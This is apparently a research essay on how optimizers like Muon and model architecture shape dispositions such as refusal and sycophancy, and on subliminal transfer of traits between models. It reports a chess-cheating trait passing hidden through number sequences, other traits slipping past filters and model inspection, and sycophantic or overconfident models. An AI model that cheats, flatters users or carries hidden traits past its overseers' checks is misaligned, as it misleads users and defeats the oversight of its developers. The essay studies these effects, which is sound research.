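Muon's broader updates may also produce more useful features. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models with each optimizer, tuning the step size separately for each. They trained language models with 124 million weights (three seeds) and 354 million weights (one seed). They then introduced typing errors into ordinary web text by adding, dropping, swapping or replacing letters. The models trained with Muon predicted the damaged text better than those trained with Adam, at both sizes and for every type of error.

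Features learned with Muon also transferred better. After fine-tuning with Adam on three sets of instructions and answers, models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity on new examples than those pretrained with Adam. For images, Ruan and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. In all eight combinations of network and task, Muon's features did at least as well as those from Adam and SGD.

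They link these advantages to two internal measurements. One is the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the last layer of the image transformer, the margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. The other is the effective rank of the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. In the smaller language model, the effective rank averaged 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

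Effective rank can change without any change in behavior. Suppose a layer passes on two independent numbers, one typically ten times as large as the other. Their effective rank is about 1.06. If the layer multiplied the smaller number by 10 and the next layer divided it by 10, the effective rank would rise to 2, but the model's outputs would stay the same. Optimizers with Muon-like updates also don't always raise effective rank. In the MNIST experiments of Pascanu and colleagues, Shampoo, whose update closely resembles Muon's, produced a lower effective rank than AdamW.

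The tests with typing errors measure capability directly, but Ruan and colleagues compared models with the same amount of training, not the same loss. A model that predicts clean text better will usually also predict text with a few errors better. A fairer test of robustness would compare how much the errors raise each model's loss, or compare models equally good on clean text. Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon produces a larger margin than Adam at equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier with an idealized structure.

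A model pretrained with Muon might refuse harmful requests more consistently because it could recognize them despite misspellings. This assumes that refusal depends on the more robust features. If a model is inclined to comply with harmful requests, understanding misspelled ones better would equally help it comply.

### Fine-tuning and memorization

Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, and others may then fine-tune the model for their own purposes. How an optimizer affects what survives these later stages could matter more for dispositions than how it affects pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 small with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each version with several optimizers on instructions, mathematics or code. They measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on ordinary web text.

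For the same amount of learning, each model forgot least when it was fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics. AdamW gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than Muon or LoRA, a popular method that trains only small added matrices. They could not test the reverse case because they had no suitable model of this size pretrained with Muon.

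Their explanation starts from an approximation of the damage that a change $\Delta W$ in a weight matrix does to earlier learning:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the matrix's input when the model processes pretraining text. A change to the matrix does little damage if it has little effect on the matrix's output for these inputs. Pretraining with AdamW tends to produce sparse inputs, in which a few numbers are much larger than the rest, while Muon tends to produce more even ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that updates from the same family of optimizers as the one used in pretraining suit the inputs that pretraining has produced.

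If the result applies to refusal, fine-tuning a Muon-trained model such as Kimi K3 with AdamW might weaken its refusals more than fine-tuning it with Muon would. Loss on web text doesn't measure this, because a model can predict web text as well as before while refusing less often. The relevant inputs in the formula would be those the model produces for harmful requests, which may differ from those for ordinary text. Measuring refusals before and after fine-tuning with each optimizer would test this directly.

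Liu and colleagues also compared a model pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon to one pretrained and fine-tuned with AdamW. The Muon model began fine-tuning with a lower loss on all three kinds of task. After fine-tuning, it kept a clear advantage on instructions and a slight one on code, but did slightly worse than the AdamW model on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspected that Muon leads a model to memorize examples before learning the patterns in them.

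To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens in random order. A model can predict ordinary text partly from the patterns of the language, but it can only memorize shuffled text. They then gave each model 128 tokens of its training text and checked whether it continued with exactly the right tokens:

| Optimizer | Next 8 tokens right, ordinary text | Next 8 tokens right, shuffled text | Training loss |
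|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

The optimizers seem to have directed learning toward different parts of the data. Muon had the lowest training loss and a higher score on shuffled text, but the lowest score on ordinary text. If it had scored higher on shuffled text only because it had made more progress, it should also have scored highest on ordinary text. This does not prove that Muon learns patterns poorly, because the test used training text, so the score for ordinary text also includes some memorization.

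The test measures capability, but memorization could also affect a disposition that a developer teaches with few examples. A model might memorize 1,000 refusals without learning what the requests had in common. It would then refuse those requests but answer reworded versions. It might also admit ignorance only on the questions in its training examples. A developer could detect this by testing the model on new wordings and subjects, whatever the optimizer.

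### Why the loss curves hardly moved

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing AdamW's settings hardly moved the curve that relates loss on general text to loss on test questions. They varied no other optimizer, so their result doesn't cover a switch to Muon and doesn't necessarily contradict these findings.

The losses that Liu and colleagues measured after pretraining, before any fine-tuning, suggest that such a switch might move the curve:

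| Text | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages, as in pretraining) | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Magicoder (code) | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

Muon's advantage was seven to nine times as large on the other texts as on web pages. If both models were on the same curve, it would have to be very steep. Instructions, worked mathematics and code are less common on the web than ordinary prose, so a larger gain on them would fit Wang and colleagues' finding about rare facts. However, the table includes only one pretrained model per optimizer, and a different seed or step size might give a smaller gap.

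Even if Muon left the curve unchanged, the models could still rely on different features. In the pixel experiment, shape and pixel agree in every ordinary test image, so a network can score well using either. The choice affects its answers only when the two conflict. Similarly, a model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words and one that refuses them because they are harmful could have almost the same loss on a typical set of requests.

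An experiment comparing the dispositions of models trained with different optimizers should include requests whose tone doesn't match their content, such as harmless questions with alarming words and harmful ones in polite, technical language. It should keep the rest of the training the same and use several seeds. It should also try both optimizers in post-training, because a mismatch between the pretraining and post-training optimizers could otherwise look like an effect of Muon itself.

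## Whether traits pass between models of different design

Laboratories often train models on text that other models wrote. For example, much of the post-training data for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid came from stronger teacher models, and Chinese laboratories have reportedly trained on Western models' outputs. If a habit such as flattery passes from teacher to student this way, two models can share it even though their developers never chose it. A difference in architecture might or might not stop the habit from passing.

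Whether a trait passes between models of different design depends on whether it shows in the text the student model learns from. A student can imitate a habit that appears in the teacher model's answers. Traits can also pass through text unrelated to them, but this works much better between copies of the same model.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data, and they called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the system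 prompt, on the remaining answers. Afterward, the student often names the owl as its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues had other models inspect the numbers, but this did not reveal the teacher's preference for owls. When they shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, much less of the preference passed to the student. The preference also largely failed to pass when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

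Traits more serious than a favorite animal, such as a disposition to cheat when fair play is possible, can also pass between copies of one model by this hidden route. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, adjusted a Qwen model so that it cheated at a computer chess game, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 percent for control students.

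### Why shared starting weights should matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which is easiest to follow for a very small change in the weights. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by $\delta$. For an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, let the matrix $J$ describe how each weight affects the output. The teacher's output then changes by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step toward the teacher's new output, its weights change by

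$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second formula compares the directions of the teacher's and student's changes. Its value is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step, the student's step moves the student closer to the trait or leaves it where it was.

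For example, suppose that training the teacher to favor owls raises one of its weights, and that raising this weight also makes the number 7 more likely. The teacher then produces slightly more 7s. A student with the same starting weights can learn to produce more 7s by raising the same weight, which also makes it favor owls. In a student with different starting weights, raising the weight that makes it favor owls might make 7 less likely. Training that student to produce more 7s would then lower the weight and make the student favor owls less.

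Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no purpose. They trained a teacher on real digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognize digits it had never seen, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher.

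The argument shows that a trait should pass between models with the same starting weights, at least for small steps. It doesn't rule out a trait passing between models with different starting weights, so that has to be tested.

Models whose weight matrices have different shapes cannot have the same starting weights. Most architectural changes therefore change the starting weights too, and an experiment has to separate their effects.

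### Experiments with separately trained models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common. The researchers used Pythia transformers with 160 million weights and OLMo transformers with about 1 billion weights, which their developers had trained on several different bodies of text. The public Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in starting weights turned out to have the same starting weights, so the researchers trained two new ones.

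Each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. It then wrote number sequences, and students trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on sequences from the same base model without the preference. The researchers measured the probability that each student gave to the animal in 50 new sentences, and counted the students that scored higher than every control:

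| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
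| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Some preference passed from teacher to student in every row of the table, and between Pythia and OLMo it passed in both directions. In the Pythia and OLMo row, 774 students beat every control, while a count above 229 would have been unlikely if the teacher's preference had made no difference. So models don't need to share starting weights or an architecture for a preference to pass between them.

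The effect is much weaker between different models, however. The median rise covers only the students that beat every control, and only 14 percent of the students in the last row did. Those students typically gained 2.5 percentage points. The animals had starting probabilities of about 0.1 to 4 percent, so this gain isn't negligible, but it is far less than the 35 points between copies of one Pythia model. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training on numbers, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

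Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. They prompted a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write one million number sequences. They then trained two student models on the sequences, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an unprompted copy of the Qwen model. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. They ran each setting with only one seed, but runs on 200,000 of the sequences, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap.

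In another case, nothing passed between models of different design. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then removed everything related to counting or spelling from its answers to ordinary instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent on letter counting after training on these answers. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control and 9.8 percent before training. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9 percent, so the lack of transfer was not due to an inability to learn the task. Letter counting is a capability, and a disposition might transfer differently.

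The student's training method also affects how much of a trait passes to it. With 25,800 sequences, Feng and colleagues got a student to name cats 87 percent of the time by training a very small set of added weights, but only 3 percent by training all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, the preference passed strongly with both methods.

The optimizer also mattered. With the same number of training steps, a student trained with SGD acquired the preference from 100,000 different sequences but not from 10,000 repeated many times, while one trained with AdamW acquired it even from the repeated set. This is direct evidence that the optimizer can affect whether a preference appears when the training data stay the same, but a comparison of AdamW with SGD provides little evidence about the effect of switching to Muon.

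### Two explanations for the barrier

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute the hidden transfer to a steering vector, a set of values that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal state. They calculated the average change in the teacher's state caused by the prompt to love cats. When they removed this change while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they added it to a model without the prompt, a student trained on the resulting numbers did pick up the preference. The student's state shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

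According to this account, a steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats and also changes unrelated outputs, such as numbers, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the references to cats, which any reader would recognize, but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student built from the same base model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a student built from a different base model, a vector for cats changes numbers differently, so learning it would not help the student predict the teacher's numbers.

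Blank and colleagues tested whether traits pass between models using Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They extracted vectors for ten traits from each model and measured whether adding a model's own vector helped it predict text from a teacher with the same trait. The vectors reliably helped when the text came from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The vectors did help two versions of OLMo with different post-training predict each other's text.

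Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, instead emphasize accidental connections throughout the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten sets of noise. Noise should have weakened the change if the preference passed through meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. The result suggests that the teacher and student need to share the same accidental connections. If so, giving them different noise should weaken the transfer, but Hadley and Gultepe did not test this or different base models.

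The two accounts differ on what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of a prompted teacher did not behave like models with an added steering vector, and that a vector trained directly on such a teacher's numbers did not reliably pass on the preference. The papers use different models and extract their vectors differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Dubiński and colleagues also found limits to the steering account. Their best single trained vector raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8 percent, while their best student reached 59.8 percent and did better on counts outside the teacher's training range.

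I don't think the disagreement matters much for judging the effect of architecture. In both accounts, the barrier comes from accidental features of particular weights, which two separately trained models would not share even if their designs were identical.

Neither account easily explains why traits still transfer slightly between different models. An experiment by Tang and colleagues may help explain it. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and the OLMo students 5 to 36 percent. Part of the signal can therefore be that some numbers appear more often. If two models associate a number with an animal because both were trained on the same kind of text, such a signal could work in both.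 The experiment did not test this between different models, and in earlier experiments with larger models, the order of the numbers mattered much more.

### Traits that show in the text or the probabilities

A student model can imitate a habit that shows in its teacher's text without having the teacher's weights. If a teacher praises every business plan before mentioning its flaws, a student that trains on thousands of these answers lowers its loss by giving more probability to praise, whether it uses softmax attention, linear attention or hundreds of experts. The design can affect how much the student learns. For instance, the same preference data raised Olmo 3's score on hard mathematics much more than Olmo Hybrid's. But there is no reason to expect a change of architecture to block the habit.

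The trait can also pass between models through text that looks neutral. In the phantom transfer experiment, Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher model to favor something, such as Catholicism, and had it answer ordinary instructions. They removed answers that mentioned the subject and had a language model reject those with subtle hints of the preference. Student models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

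Feng and colleagues later traced this to faint clues in the wording. They found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the released answers about Catholicism. A different language model, given the same judging instructions, rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained such words and 2 percent of those that didn't. When they used this model to filter newly generated answers, the student models named Catholicism about half as often in one training setup. Since these words mean much the same to any model trained on a wide range of text, a different design offers little protection against them.

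A student picks up even more when it trains on a teacher's probabilities. In a second set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. Each teacher had learned from thousands of synthetic documents that people love bears more than any other animal. The researchers removed passages that mentioned bears, but the preference still passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of it than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

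The preference seems to have transferred because the teacher's probabilities revealed it. A teacher ranked words related to the animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as its base model did, even in passages unrelated to animals. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, as one would expect if a hidden signal were also present.

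In its final post-training, DeepSeek-V4 also learns to match its teachers' probabilities, although those teachers are DeepSeek's own specialist models. A laboratory that buys answers from a competitor usually gets the text without the full probabilities, so it would receive less of this signal.

### How much protection a different architecture gives

A different architecture gives almost no protection against habits that show in the training text. If two laboratories train on answers from the same teacher model, and that model flatters users, both of their models may flatter too, and using one to check the other helps little.

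Separately trained models are well protected against hidden signals, though not immune. This protection seems to come from their separate weights, with a different architecture adding little. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, 19 percent of Pythia students beat every control when only starting weights and data order differed, compared with 14 percent between Pythia and OLMo. The typical rise among successful students was larger between Pythia and OLMo. The comparisons used different sets of animals and training runs, so these small differences mean little, but they give no sign that a different architecture protects a student much better than a separate training run does.

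Hidden traits may also pass between models of different design if one was built from the other. DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp from a checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus and added sparse attention. The two models' weights still have much in common, so I expect traits to pass between them fairly easily despite the different attention. Anyone with both sets of weights could test this by training each model on number sequences generated by the other.

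The evidence covers only modest differences in architecture. Pythia, OLMo, and the Qwen2.5 and Llama models that Feng and colleagues compared are all ordinary transformers with softmax attention. A controlled test for the Chinese designs would use a transformer and a linear-attention hybrid trained on the same data, with a teacher and a student of each kind. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are close enough to this setup for a first attempt.

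The traits shown to pass between different architectures are also mostly trivial ones, such as favorite animals, trees and colors, and the models are mainly far smaller than commercial ones. The chess experiment involved a more serious trait but used only one base model. Some of these studies may not measure a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when every teacher likes the same animal, a student that names it may have learned to like it or may have picked up only the concept. Blank and colleagues mention that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal, which suggests a real preference. The distinction would matter more for refusal or flattery, because a model that picked up only the concept of harm might refuse more requests or answer them in more harmful detail.

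## What the released models can and cannot show

Anyone can ask Kimi, DeepSeek and gpt-oss the same questions and compare the answers. Identifying which architecture or optimizer choice caused a difference is much harder, because the models also differ in data and post-training. Laboratories also copy each other's designs within months, so a company's name is a poor guide to its model's design.

### How far designs differ in practice

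The table sets recent Chinese models beside open Western ones.

| Model | Developer | Attention | Mixture of experts | Optimizer for most matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | Compressed sparse and heavily compressed layers | Yes (384) | Muon |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Kimi Delta Attention, with MLA in 24 of 93 layers | Yes (896) | Muon |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba, China | Gated DeltaNet, with softmax attention in every fourth layer | Yes | Muon (in the later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) |
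| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax, China | Sparse attention | Yes (128) | AdamW (in the earlier MiniMax-01) |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI, United States | Full attention in some layers, sliding windows in others | Yes (32) | AdamW |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, United States | Full attention in some layers, sliding windows in others | Yes | Muon |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, United States | Mamba layers, with some softmax attention | Yes | AdamW |
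| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute, United States | Full attention in some layers, sliding windows in others | No | AdamW |
| Olmo Hybrid | Allen Institute, United States | Gated DeltaNet, with softmax attention in every fourth layer | No | AdamW |

Attention varies most. Nearly all the large models are mixtures of experts, and Muon is now common in both countries.

Designs have spread quickly between competitors. Moonshot based K2's architecture, including its latent attention, on DeepSeek-V3. According to *Kimi K2*, both models have 61 layers, but K2 has more experts and half as many attention heads (64 instead of 128). In Moonshot's tests on small models, doubling the number of heads lowered validation loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent. In a model with 384 experts, going from 64 to 128 heads would have increased the computation needed at a context length of 128,000 tokens by 83 percent.

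DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, which Moonshot had been the first to use at this scale. Moonshot put DeepSeek's sparse attention into K3.1 Pro. Qwen and Olmo Hybrid both use Gated DeltaNet. The Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among the hybrids that use Mamba layers instead.

K2 therefore resembles DeepSeek-V3 more closely than Moonshot's own K3. If K2 and K3 share a behavior that DeepSeek-V3 lacks, their attention mechanisms are unlikely to be the cause.

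The leading closed Western models can't serve as a comparison group, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their flagship models. Interconnects puts the chance that one of the three frontier models uses recurrent layers at about even, and calls this "a total guess". Someone who finds that Kimi K3 and Claude behave differently can't attribute the difference to linear attention, since Claude may use it too.

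### Kimi K2 and the Muon explanation

After Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, some users noticed that it flattered them less than other models and was more willing to disagree. Several wondered whether Muon was responsible. In the social media thread *Muon optimizer learns more from rare data than Adam*, Kellogg asks whether the finding in the title explains K2's "vibe". Others have pointed out how much Kimi's answers differ from Llama's and Claude's, and suggest that the difference comes partly from the optimizer and partly from Moonshot's careful choice of data.

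Blunt criticism and unusual prose styles are rare in web text. If Muon learns rare patterns better than AdamW does, a model trained with Muon might retain more of these styles and sound less like average web text.

Part of this argument has support. Wang and colleagues found that Muon helps with rare data, though only for facts and in a small model. Muon also measurably affects the weights of larger models. *Kimi K2* mentions that the weight matrices of Moonlight, Moonshot's 16-billion-weight model, had a higher effective rank than matrices trained with Adam. But nobody has connected effective rank to tone. The argument also doesn't predict which rare style a model should adopt, since elaborate courtesy is rare on the web too.

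### Rival explanations in Moonshot's own report

K2's training data differed from other models' data in ways that could affect its knowledge and style. Moonshot prompted a language model to rewrite part of the pretraining text in varied styles and from varied perspectives, then checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. It also rewrote mathematical documents in the style of study notes.

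K2's score on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the data. K2 scored 31.0 percent, 3.3 points more than a later version of DeepSeek-V3. The lead could come from the Muon optimizer, from training on rewritten text, from K2's larger size or from all three. Muon is a plausible cause because the two architectures are similar and SimpleQA covers many obscure facts, where Muon should help. But rewriting also raised the score when Moonshot tested it on an early checkpoint of K2. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 percent, and one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9. That gain of about 5 points is larger than K2's lead over DeepSeek-V3, although the gain in the final model may have been smaller because Moonshot rewrote its large collections at most twice.

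Moonshot also made a large set of synthetic examples of tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real tools, invented over 20,000 more, and generated thousands of agents to use them. Language models simulated users with different communication styles, and a judge model kept only the sessions in which the agent completed its task. Because the examples were selected for task completion rather than for pleasing the user, training on them could make a model brisker, but Moonshot didn't measure this.

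Reinforcement learning is the most direct explanation for K2's terse, unflattering style. For open-ended requests, K2 generated several answers and compared them in pairs against written rubrics, and the preferred answers earned more reward. One rubric favors answers that avoid unwarranted flattery. Another forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" A third penalizes explanations of why the model's own answer is good. Moonshot also set a length limit for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded it. These rewards should produce the same style whichever optimizer is used.

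Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward decisive answers, so K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should. If K2 turned out to be both less flattering and more overconfident than comparable models, the rubrics would explain the combination, but nothing about Muon links the two.

Muon could still have contributed. Moonshot used it for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so no stage of K2's training shows what the same data would have produced with AdamW.

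An inexpensive experiment could remove some of the uncertainty, because Moonshot released K2's base model along with the finished one. Someone could give the base model another developer's post-training, without the rubrics. If the unflattering manner disappeared, Moonshot's post-training would be the likely cause. If it survived, the cause would lie in pretraining, though the experiment would not show whether the rewritten text or the optimizer was responsible. The new post-training should use Muon, which *Kimi K2* recommends for fine-tuning K2, because a mismatch between optimizers might itself change the model's manner.

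### Measurements of sycophancy in K2 and later models

Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech, gives some support to the claim that K2 flatters less. The tested model holds 30 conversations of 20 turns each with a simulated user who trusts easily and may drift into conspiracy theories, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that K2 ranked fifth overall and had the lowest sycophancy score, and that OpenAI's o3 came closest to that score.

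K2 also plays the simulated user in this test, so it is the only model tested in conversation with a copy of itself. Because it may respond differently to text in its own style, its score is not fully comparable with the others.

Spiral-Bench results give a reason to doubt that architecture explains K2's manner. The Decoder reports an overall safety score of 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, compared with more than 86 for GPT-5 and o3. R1 has DeepSeek-V3's architecture, which is close to K2's. Two models with nearly the same attention and experts can therefore score very differently. This isn't evidence against Muon as an explanation, because DeepSeek trained R1's base model with AdamW.

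Later models are a better test of the Muon explanation. If Muon made models less flattering, others trained with it should be less flattering too. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how strongly models validated people who described real-world conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the K2 series, was in the middle with GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4, trained with Muon, was in the moderate-to-high range with Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

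These results make it unlikely that Muon alone is enough to produce a model that rarely flatters, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. DeepSeek V4 might have flattered even more with AdamW, and comparing finished products can't show whether it would have. The positions of K2 and K2.6 also come from different tests, so they don't prove that the series became more flattering.

Changing a model's instructions seems to shift its behavior in the same direction across many designs. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in long conversations, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model ran with a baseline prompt and with a factual one. Under the factual prompt, every model broke the test's rules against sycophancy less often and broke two of its other rules more often. Models of different designs may still differ in how much they flatter.

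### What "same architecture" means in the leaderboard data

Large collections of models avoid the problem of relying on a single case. Kim and colleagues used all 60,726 pairs that can be formed from the 349 models on their larger leaderboard. They fitted a formula for the rate of shared wrong answers that adds up the contributions of several properties of the pair:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.398 + 0.076\,(\text{same architecture}) + 0.066\,(\text{same company}) + \dots$$

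With the models' size, generation and accuracy held equal, a shared architecture is associated with 7.6 points more agreement. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as an architecture.

Here the architecture is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. These names correspond only loosely to differences in design. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 have separate classes, but all three are transformers with softmax attention and differ only in details. Models that Meta, DeepSeek and the developer of Falcon trained separately share the Llama class. One adaptation of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium uses the Mistral class, although Phi-3 Medium itself has its own class.

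Models in the same class often share weights as well. Lamarck, Homer and Rombos, for example, include versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Two such models agree partly because they started as the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of same-class pairs descend from one base model, and that the agreement rate for those pairs is 25 points higher than for others. That alone would produce a gap of 7.5 points, even if design had no effect.

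Two possible causes occur together here, so the data can't show which one produced the effect. This is called confounding, and the size of the dataset doesn't fix it. The standard error of the 0.076 is only 0.001, but it measures how precisely the formula fits these pairs, not whether architecture is the cause. The standard error is probably also too small, because each model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

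Models with different company labels can also be related. On the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. If they share an origin, an analysis that groups models by company would wrongly treat them as independent.

The formula also includes a term for each model that is a mixture of experts. Both terms were close to zero (0.001 and 0.005), which gives no sign that mixtures' errors are more or less similar to those of other models. But the terms don't show whether two mixtures make similar errors. All of these figures concern wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't directly measure refusal or flattery.

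### Whether Mamba adds diversity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at a real difference in architecture. They compared the state-space model Falcon3 Mamba with three transformers of similar size. To measure similarity, they corrected the observed agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

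Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same answer if each picked answers at random according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree. Two unrelated models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82 percent of the time. If they agreed 84 percent of the time instead, $\kappa$ would be 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

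| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

The two Falcon models are the most similar pair among the base models. They have different architectures but come from the same developer. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse.

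The same figures also give some evidence that architecture has an effect. Falcon3 Mamba was consistently less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, with similarity values roughly 40 percent as high. By this measure, Falcon3 Mamba would have been the better second model for catching Llama's mistakes, provided it was accurate enough to be useful.

Accuracy is another possible reason for this gap, because more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, while the Mamba version answered 34 percent correctly. Goel and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral models within 5 percent of the Mamba model's accuracy, but the Falcon transformer had no such match. They didn't control the training data either, and each design is represented by a single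 model.

Instruction tuning raised the similarity of every pair of models. Similarity between the Falcon transformer and Mistral rose almost sevenfold. Even the Mamba model became four to six times as similar to the transformers from other companies as before. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers tune their models on similar instructions. If so, post-training may remove much of whatever diversity separate pretraining creates.

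### An experiment with 24 runs

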